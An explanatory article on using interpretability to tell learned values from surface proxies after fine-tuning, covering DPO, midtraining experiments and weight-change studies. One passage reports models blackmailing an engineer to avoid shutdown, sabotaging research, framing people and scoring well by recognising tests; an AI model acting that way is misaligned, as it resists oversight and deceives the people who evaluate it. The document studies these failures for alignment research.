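# Using mechanistic interpretability to check whether a trained model has learned a value or only a surface pattern

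## What separates a learned value from a surface pattern?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Much of the work concerns large language models, which first learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it and are then trained further to act as helpful, honest assistants. In this second stage, developers supply examples of good responses, or judgements about which responses are better, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs resemble the good ones. This training acts on behaviour, so it does not guarantee that the network has acquired anything like honesty, and the outputs may not show whether it has.

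A value, as used here, is a standard that guides a model's choices across many situations, including ones unlike its training. This definition concerns only what the choices depend on, not whether the model feels or intends anything. A proxy is something that correlated with the intended value in training and that the model may have learned to pursue instead. The shallowest kind of proxy is a surface pattern, a habit tied to wording, format, topic or setting. Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest. The model may become honest, or it may learn to assert whatever its graders tend to believe, or it may only learn to use cautious phrases when answering factual questions. These three outcomes could look much the same in ordinary conversation for a long time.

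### How fine-tuning works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning being studied.

Supervised fine-tuning works from demonstrations. Each example pairs a prompt *x* with a response *y* that the developer wants, and training searches for weights that make this quantity, the loss, small:

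$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to token *t* of the response, given the prompt x and the earlier tokens y_{<t}. Lowering the loss means raising the probability of the demonstrated response, token by token.

Preference training works from judgements of which of two or more responses is better. The older way of doing it has two stages: developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict the judgements, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly:

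$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

*D* is the set of comparisons, and 𝔼 is the average over that set. In each comparison, *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the winning response and *y_l* is the losing one. π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, usually the model at the start of preference training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

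The formula comes from reinforcement learning from preferences, which usually maximises a reward *r* minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the reference model. The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A standard assumption about comparisons is that the probability of one response beating another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, leaving the expression in the brackets.

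At the start of training, the model and the reference assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the winning response by 5 and lowers the log-probability of the losing response by 5, the difference in the brackets becomes 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

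Neither loss has a term for why a response was good. A comparison records only which answer won. If the winning answers in a dataset are always both more honest and more formal, a network that tracks honesty and a network that tracks formality can reach the same loss. Which one training produces depends on what the network could already compute and on the details of the optimisation.

### What there is to look at inside a model

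Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta discussed often below, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and then a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

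The residual stream is one example of a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which a concept or trait appears to vary. If *h* is the residual stream at some token and *d* is a vector of length 1 pointing along the line, the dot product *h·d* gives the position of *h* along the line. If a model had a direction for cost, *h·d* might be high at "caviar" and low at "lentils". Researchers assume that concepts correspond to single directions, and this assumption has worked often enough that they build most of their methods on it.

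Four of those methods recur often. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a product is cheap. Steering adds or removes a direction in the activations to see how behaviour changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run or model into another to see which parts produce an effect. Model diffing compares the insides of two versions of a model to find what training changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that adding the difference back into a model's activations produced text in a format like that of the fine-tuning data.

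### Three explanations for the same good behaviour

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a deliberately trivial example. A developer wants a model to prefer affordable, accessible things to expensive, scarce ones. The only training data are chat transcripts in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. After fine-tuning on them, the model recommends cream cheese. There are at least three possible explanations of what it has learned.

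The model may have learned the value, in which case it recommends cream cheese because cream cheese is affordable. It may instead have learned a broad proxy, such as favouring American things. Cream cheese is an American staple and Brie is French, so a model with that preference would also give the correct answer throughout the transcripts. Or it may have learned only a surface pattern, a handful of opinions about named cheeses that don't follow from any broader preference.

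The accounts make different predictions about new choices. The items below, all invented except the first, show which comparisons would distinguish the accounts.

| Choice | If it learned affordability | If it learned American origin | If it learned a habit about cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese or Brie (in the training data) | Cream cheese | Cream cheese | Cream cheese |
| A cheap American cheese or a costly French one, both new to it | The American cheese | The American cheese | Probably the American cheese, by resemblance |
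| A cheap poster or a costly painting, both American | The poster | Whatever the base model would choose | Whatever the base model would choose |
| A cheap imported car or a costly American one | The import | The American car | Whatever the base model would choose |

The second row is a new situation, but all three accounts still make the same prediction. The third row separates affordability from the other two accounts but doesn't distinguish between those two. Only the last row gives each account a different prediction.

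The three explanations also predict different things about the network's internals. If affordability guides the model, activations that track cost should influence its answers about cheese, paintings and cars alike, and removing them should weaken the preference in all three areas. If American origin guides it, removing information about cost should leave its choices roughly the same, while removing information about national origin should change them. If the model has only learned a habit about cheese, whatever fine-tuning changed should come into play mainly when the text concerns cheese, and neither removal should matter much. Finding a representation of cost would not distinguish between these explanations, because a model trained on a large part of the internet probably represents cost whether or not anyone has fine-tuned it on cheese.

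A preference for American things, if it really governed choices about cars, films and trade policy, would itself be a value by the definition above, but the wrong one. Whether a learned standard is broad is therefore a separate question from whether it is the intended one. A trained network may also combine the three accounts, giving some weight to cost, some to national origin and some to the word "Brie". Because of this, and because training on one value can shift others, it would be a little surprising if the evidence supported only one account.

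### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues carried out this thought experiment with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had been pretrained but not yet trained in conversation. They wrote two model specifications, or model specs, which are documents in which a developer sets out how a model should behave and why. Both specs supported the same cheese preferences, but one justified them by affordability and the other by support for America. The team then generated a set of documents discussing each spec and trained one copy of the model on each set. They call this stage model spec midtraining because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning. Finally, they used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

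The team has published the pro-America documents as part of its *Model Spec Midtraining* collection. The 6,400 documents are written as product reviews, podcast transcripts, audit reports, newsletters and forum threads. All concern an assistant named Llama that judges cheese by whether it represents American identity and supports American industry. The largest group, 1,600 documents, covers what makes a cheese American, including where it is made. Another 1,400 cover how Llama talks about its preferences, and 1,400 set out what the collection labels its "Core Nationalistic Philosophy". The rest cover American cheeses that Llama likes (1,200) and foreign ones that it dislikes (800).

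In the discussion under the *Model Spec Midtraining* post, a reader worried that a model which already had some conception of itself might read the training documents as describing a role to play. A team member replied that, by default, the model trains on the documents first and learns that it is the Llama they describe only during later instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

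The team asked about things that did not appear in the cheese transcripts and counted how often each model's preferences matched a given value. In areas such as art, literature, fashion and transportation, the model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred the more affordable items. On political questions about economics and culture, the model trained on the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-America positions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. They also tested models that had the documents and some general instruction tuning but no cheese transcripts. These expressed the values less often in the new areas, which suggests that the cheese data contributed to the effect. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the study, adds that the documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence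 of the value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough.

The experiment establishes one thing firmly. The same fine-tuning data can leave one model favouring cheap goods and another favouring American positions, so the data alone did not fix what either model learned. How much the cheese transcripts contributed is less certain. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, point out that the documents could work by two routes. They might simply make a model more pro-American, cheese or no cheese, which would hardly be surprising after 1,400 documents of nationalist philosophy. Or they might change what the model takes from the cheese transcripts, which is the more interesting claim. To isolate the second route one has to subtract the first. With *T* for how strongly a model shows the trait, the quantity of interest is

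$$[T(\text{documents, cheese}) - T(\text{no documents, cheese})] - [T(\text{documents, no cheese}) - T(\text{no documents, no cheese})]$$

and it should come out above zero if the documents have an extra effect in combination with the cheese data.

Baines and colleagues measured it on six models, for both values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. On Llama, the figure was +0.160 for America (95% confidence interval +0.110 to +0.210) and −0.040 for affordability (−0.083 to +0.003). The pattern was reversed on Mistral's Nemo, with +0.199 for affordability and +0.010 for America. In three of the six models, the pro-America documents produced stronger pro-America sentiment without the cheese transcripts than with them. The reproduction was approximate, with one seed per case and without some of the original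 data and scoring code, so it does not overturn the four-seed result. But given these mixed results, the cheese experiment is better evidence that training data can be ambiguous than that a few opinions about cheese will reliably elicit a value.

### Why behaviour leaves the question open

The rival explanations agree by construction across the training distribution, which is the range of situations that the training data cover. Two models that give the same answers to every prompt in that range have the same loss and pass the same tests. Testing on held-out transcripts does not help, because the same features are correlated in those transcripts too. A million more transcripts about cream cheese and Brie would strengthen the evidence that the model prefers cream cheese, but they would not show why.

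A second experiment by Baines and colleagues shows that this agreement can hide a large difference. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, assigns crews to voyages in an invented world of sea trade. The researchers first trained one version on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and turn-taking that ignore cost. They trained another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave both versions the same 8,192 worked assignments, in which the crew the charter required was always the most profitable choice too. On voyages where the two standards favoured different crews, the first version chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and the second chose the profitable crew 92% of the time.

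The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposing standard. Charter-following in the first version fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second from 92% to 46%. In conversation, however, the altered charter model was hard to tell from the original, since both knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate. A model's choices are evidently better evidence of its values than what it says about them. The reversal was also partial. The original charter model kept choosing the charter's crew as the researchers raised that crew's price, whereas the altered model chose it less and less, as one might expect if it put some weight on each standard.

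This kind of failure is usually called goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The term goes back to 2021 work by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level, then moved the coin. The agent still ran capably to the right-hand end and ignored the coin.

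Every test outside the training distribution works the way moving the coin does, by separating two things that training kept together. Such a test can rule out only explanations that predict a different result. Li and colleagues' questions about art and fashion are evidence against the idea that the affordability model had learned only a few facts about cheese, but they are much weaker evidence against proxies that resemble affordability. Cheap things also tend to be common, familiar and unpretentious, and a model that favoured any of these qualities would often choose the cheaper item in art, fashion and transportation as well. To exclude familiarity, someone has to think of it and then write questions about cheap things that few people have heard of, and there will still be other proxies to exclude.

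Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into the practical version of this problem. Its researchers had found that Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempts to train this out. The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which an assistant with a strong goal gets an unethical opportunity to advance it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the opportunity. Its average rate of misconduct over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned openly about its ethics brought the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the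 amount of such data brought it to about 1%.

Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can improve its score on that test without making it behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. It still misbehaved in situations very different from those scenarios, much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that after such training, a low score on the test is no longer a sign of good conduct elsewhere. A model can also score well because it recognises that it is being tested.

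Training data that resembled the test much less worked better. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself never has anything to gain from misconduct. Three million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement on the three tests as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The test-like data probably taught something closer to a habit about a certain kind of scenario, while the advice taught something more general. But the comparison does not isolate distance from the test as the cause, because in a final step Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the company's constitution, its published account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step the misconduct rate was 19%,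 so the quality of the reasoning in the data evidently mattered a great deal, whatever the setting.

Sonnet 4's good behaviour also seemed to depend partly on a superficial detail, the AI's name. In a version of the sabotage test, it misbehaved more when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude, although nothing morally relevant had changed. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar name weakened the model's connection to the character that safety training had shaped, so it acted as AIs do in the stories it was trained on.

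A trait that seems well established near the training data may also fade further from it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports experiments on two copies of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and the other on as many about AIs that behave badly, then trained both in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy gave better answers, as expected. In more realistic conversations, neither copy was consistently better, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad examples behaved better. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly. The documents were fictional scenarios and no safety training followed them, so the result does not directly challenge Li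 and colleagues, but it does show that whether a trait appears to generalise can depend on the choice of test.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished moral performance from moral competence. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained to UAB Reporter (2026) that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has learned a good proxy has moral performance, and one that has learned the value also has moral competence, or at least comes closer to it. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, and he objects to talk of their moral expertise because, he says, nobody has tests for it yet.

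May and his co-authors propose tests that are more exacting than most. The questions should be new, because models have already absorbed the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them. Testers should also put the same scenario in different words and formats, since researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short open reply instead of a multiple-choice answer. Finally, testers should vary both relevant and irrelevant details of a case. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. If a model's verdict changes with the weekday or the answer format, the model is relying on a surface pattern.

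Passing the test is harder to interpret than failing it. Someone has to decide in advance which considerations are relevant, and the paper acknowledges that this varies between cultures and between areas of life. The model could also be telling people what they want to hear, a possibility May raises about AI advice in general. A model that predicts what its readers would approve of will excuse the surprise party, condemn the affair and ignore the day of the week, just as a model that cares about honesty would.

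## What does preference training change in the weights?

Several explanations can fit the same behaviour, so a natural next step is to look at how training changed the network. When both versions of a model are available, subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's shows exactly how each weight changed. But the result is billions of small numbers, which are hard to summarise without losing what matters.

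### Measuring a change

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. For any one of these matrices, the change is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The simplest summary is its size. The Frobenius norm, written ‖ΔW‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. Dividing it by ‖W_base‖ gives the size of the change relative to what was there before. Researchers also report the cosine similarity between the old and new weights, which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists:

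$$\cos(W_{\text{base}}, W_{\text{tuned}}) = \frac{\langle W_{\text{base}}, W_{\text{tuned}} \rangle}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert \, \lVert W_{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the lists point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Neither number describes the structure of the change. Singular value decomposition does, by rewriting the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

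$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here *u_i* and *v_i* are vectors of length 1, and σ_i is a positive number. Each piece takes the incoming vector's component along *v_i*, multiplies it by σ_i, and adds that multiple of *u_i* to the output. The rank of the change is the number of pieces in the sum. The squared Frobenius norm of the change equals the sum of the squared σ_i, so we can calculate what fraction of it comes from the few largest pieces.

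Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method, limits the rank of the weight change in advance. It freezes W_base and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is the change, ΔW. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, *B* might have 8 columns and *A* 8 rows. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and ΔW cannot have a rank above 8, whatever the data. A low-rank difference in a LoRA-trained model is therefore a result of the method and isn't evidence about the preference. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made concentrated, low-rank changes to a model that reasons about chess, but a similar caution may apply because the training used an adapter.

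The results differ for ordinary training, which can change every weight. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven training algorithms, including DPO. They found that only 5% to 30% of the weights changed appreciably, but these weights were spread across nearly every matrix, and the change to almost every matrix had nearly full rank. A sparse change can have full rank. For example, changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is a full-rank change that affects only one weight in 4,096, while adding the same non-zero number to every entry is a rank-1 change that affects all of them. Papers on fine-tuning sometimes conflate whether a change is small, sparse, low-rank or confined to a few layers, although these are four separate properties.

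The DPO loss itself helps to explain the sparsity. If *z* is the quantity inside σ in that loss, the gradient for one comparison is

$$\nabla L = -\beta \, \sigma(-z) \left[ \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right]$$

If a weight affects the winning and losing responses equally, the two terms in the brackets cancel and the weight does not change. The factor σ(−z) starts at one half and falls below 0.01 once *z* reaches 5, so comparisons the model already gets right by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki, 2026) derives sparse updates from these two effects by approximating the network as linear in its weights near the starting point. Experiments on GPT-2 and on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters confirmed both effects.

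The cancellation removes only what the two responses share, so it does not remove a proxy that always accompanies the intended value. A sparse update is therefore not evidence that training has isolated the value.

### How tiny changes add up

The size of a weight change can be misleading, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a matrix computes one output from 4,096 inputs that are each +1 or −1. Every weight has size 0.02. Half of the weights have the same sign as their inputs and half have the opposite sign, so the products cancel and the output is 0.

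If training moves every weight by 0.0005 in the direction of its input's sign, each product grows by 0.0005 and the output rises to 4,096 × 0.0005, or about 2.05. The relative change in the weights is 0.0005/0.02, or 2.5%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 1/√(1 + 0.025²), or about 0.9997. If the output is the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens, the favoured token's chance of beating the other rises from 50% to 89%.

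On an unrelated input, whose signs match those of the weight change only by chance, most of the 4,096 contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.03. A change that barely affects the cosine similarity can therefore determine the output on some inputs and have almost no effect on the rest. In a real model, such shifts can also accumulate across dozens of layers.

### What DPO did to toxicity in GPT-2

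Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) described the first detailed case in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers, produce fewer insults and obscenities, then looked for what had changed.

They began by locating toxicity in the untuned model. Using 561,808 online comments with labels for toxicity, they trained a probe on the residual stream at the last layer, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched the feed-forward steps for weights that push the residual stream in the probe's direction. A feed-forward step is a sum over many neurons:

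$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The vector *k_i* determines when neuron *i* becomes active, *m_i* is how active it is, and *v_i* is the output vector that it adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such neurons in each layer. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction. The strongest of these raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them at the last layer cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, so these vectors help produce such text.

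For the preference training, the team generated 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic, with the ordinary one marked as preferred. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

Lee and colleagues found that DPO barely changed GPT-2's weights. The cosine similarity between old and new parameters was above 0.99 throughout the model, including for the toxic output vectors, but the neurons that write those vectors became less active. They attribute this to slight changes across the earlier layers, which combine into an offset, a consistent shift of the residual stream away from the regions where *k_i·x* is large enough to activate the toxic neurons. Much of the offset comes from nominally inactive neurons. GPT-2's activation function gives these a slightly negative *m_i* instead of exactly zero, so a small change to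 a neuron's output vector still shifts the residual stream a little, in the direction opposite to the change. The team could also restore the toxic behaviour without retraining, which confirmed that DPO had not removed the underlying ability.

The training data make this result cleaner than it might be with other preference data. The team generated the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 with the same probe it used to find the toxic neurons, so the preferred and rejected continuations differed along the direction in which the team later measured the effect. Human judgements of helpfulness or honesty would rarely match a single direction so closely.

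### The correction from four models

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the GPT-2 study, tested how much of the drop in toxicity after DPO the toxic neurons explain in GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. In each untuned model, the researchers set each of the 256 most toxic neurons to its average activity after DPO and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, the change should have reproduced most of the drop.

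The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. After DPO, a little over half of the neurons in each model wrote less toxicity into the residual stream than before, and the others wrote more, with a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed to the reduction into four groups, by whether the neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO.

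| Neurons that reduced toxicity | Change in activity after DPO | GPT-2 medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output towards toxicity, positive activity | Less positive | 6.9% | 28.8% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Output towards toxicity, negative activity | More negative | 39.1% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 24.4% |
| Output away from toxicity, positive activity | More positive | 3.2% | 21.3% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
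| Output away from toxicity, negative activity | Less negative | 50.9% | 28.6% | 29.8% | 25.5% |

The shares in the table count neurons, not how much each group reduces toxicity. Any neuron that reduces toxicity has to fall into one of the four groups, and in the three larger models each group holds between a fifth and a third of them, close to the quarter expected from random sorting. The table is therefore better evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons than that DPO builds four specialised mechanisms. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activity reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models.

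The team also showed that tiny changes to many neurons can add up. Without any training, they shifted the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of the neuron's output vector. Toxicity fell to DPO's level or below in all four models, though text quality also fell slightly.

The correction is more reliable than the original account because it holds across four model families, but it still covers only one trait and one set of training pairs. Toxicity is also unusually easy to find, since much of it consists of particular words, yet representing it may still take more than one direction. When the researchers described toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, and the four groups of neurons no longer separated cleanly.

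### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

In GPT-2, preference training left an existing ability in place and bypassed it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, had already found something similar in very small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly before fine-tuning. One of their experiments resembles the problem of telling a value from a proxy. They trained a model to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar, and in 99.9% of the counting examples the letter was *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could fit this data either by learning to count *b* or by counting *a* as before and adding one.

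The fine-tuned model took the shortcut, doing well on new strings only when they also contained one more *b* than *a*. A probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the model's activations. When Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model went back to counting *a*'s and got worse at its new task. They call what fine-tuning added a wrapper, meaning a minimal transformation on top of an ability the model already had.

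The outcome depended on what the model could do beforehand. When 30% of the original counting examples concerned *b*, and the shortcut worked for most but not all of the fine-tuning strings, the model learned to count *b* properly and did well even when the shortcut failed. It also recovered its original skill quickly when the team retrained it on the old task, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly amplified an existing ability. Training modestly adjusted existing abilities in both cases, but the model learned to use the proxy in one and the intended quantity in the other.

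The team found the same persistence in slightly more realistic models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, one fine-tuned model went from writing twists in 12% of its stories to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in its original training also began at 12%, but reached only 31%.

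All of these models are tiny, and Jain and colleagues did not use preference training. The wrappers they found were also concentrated in a few neurons, whereas DPO made small changes throughout the network. Lee and colleagues suspect that this difference arises because preference training penalizes drifting from the reference model, but they did not test this. The old ability survives in all of the studies, but whether the wrapper is local or diffuse seems to depend on the training method.

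### Does preference live in one layer?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, argues for a much more concentrated change. The study compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-1B, which have 16 layers, on 80 pairs of responses from a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair it measures how strongly a model favours the preferred response *y⁺* over the rejected one *y⁻*:

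$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

It then copies the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, and measures this quantity again. Patching the middle layers raised it most. A sparse regression predicting the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer gave every layer except layer 8 a coefficient of zero. At layer 9, four directions were enough to reproduce almost the full effect of the patch.

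This is weaker evidence for a single preference layer than the title suggests. The activations at layer 8 contain the accumulated output of all the layers before it, so copying them transfers the effects of weight changes anywhere in the first half of the network. The peak may only mark where enough of these effects have built up and enough layers remain to act on them. Sparse regression also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, and neighbouring layers are usually correlated. The coefficient for layer 8 was negative, so larger differences there went with smaller gains.

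The paper is inconsistent on some basic points too. It describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it DPO in a figure, and it puts the four directions' share of the variance at about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiments cover one pair of models and part of one dataset. At most, they show that the middle layers of a small Llama model are a good place to transfer the effects of tuning.

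### Is a small or local change a shallow one?

It is tempting to conclude from all this that preference training is superficial: the weights hardly move, the old abilities survive, and so the model must have learned only a surface pattern. The conclusion doesn't follow, and the simplest possible weight change shows why. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write the effect of a rank-1 LoRA adapter on an activation vector *h* as

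$$(W + b a^\top) h = W h + (a \cdot h)\, b$$

The adapter measures how far *h* lies along *a* and adds that much of *b*. Suppose adding *b* makes a model more likely to recommend something. If *a* tracks low cost, the adapter will make the model favour cheap cheese, cheap paintings and cheap cars alike. If *a* responds only to the words "cream cheese", the adapter will make the model favour only that product. The two changes can have the same norm, rank and position in the network, so measures of size or location can't show which inputs the adapter responds to.

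A small change to the weights can produce a broad value when the base model already represents the relevant concept, as it probably does with cost. A large change doesn't prove that the model has learned a value, since memorising thousands of separate opinions about cheese would also take a lot of adjustment. Because old abilities survive training, the undesirable behaviour is still available and perhaps easy to bring back. That matters for safety, but a model that is still able to lie could have learned honesty.

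Even for simple facts, the location where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. To locate a fact such as the city where the Space Needle stands, they added noise to the words "The Space Needle", which reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer.

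Edits did not work best at the layers where restoring the activations had the largest effect, though they should have if facts sat in particular layers. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between edit success and the effect of restoration was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain, but the result was the same for other measures of success and for attempts to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Hase and colleagues offer a tentative explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

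Wang and Veitch found the same problem with truthfulness, which is much closer to a value. Following earlier work, they trained probes on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, to find which 16 of its 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that carry out an attention step) best separated true answers from false ones. Steering these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and steering 16 random heads had much less effect. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

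When the researchers used a better edit, trained with a preference loss similar to DPO's and restricted to the chosen heads, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones. Both did about as well as an adapter free to act on every head. Of 24 heads that the researchers picked at random, 5 were each enough on their own, and none of the 5 had scored well on the probe. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so studying them may still reveal something about what the model knows.

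### Splitting the weights into parts

We can learn little from the size and location of a weight change, so it is more useful to know what the change responds to and what it does. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find this out for weights in general. It splits a matrix into rank-1 parts like the adapter above, each of which reads one direction and writes another. It chooses these parts so that the model uses only a few of them on any given input. Singular value decomposition also produces rank-1 parts, but it picks them by size and at right angles to each other, regardless of how the model uses them.

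In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a whole, though very small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method trains the parts together with a second network that estimates how necessary each part is at each token. The parts it rates unnecessary should be removable in any combination without changing the output. To enforce this, the method removes some combinations at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. The search guards against mistaking two parts for unnecessary when they cancel each other, since removing both would change nothing but removing either one alone would change the output.

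The decomposition produced about 10,000 working parts, of which the model used 205 on average at each token. Many were active on recognisable categories of text, and the team changed how the model predicts emotions by editing parts by hand. The decomposition is only approximate. When run on just the parts rated necessary, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training, and a longer search for damaging combinations broke it completely. It was still a considerable step beyond the method's immediate predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which had got no further in language models than toy examples and a single layer of GPT-2 small.

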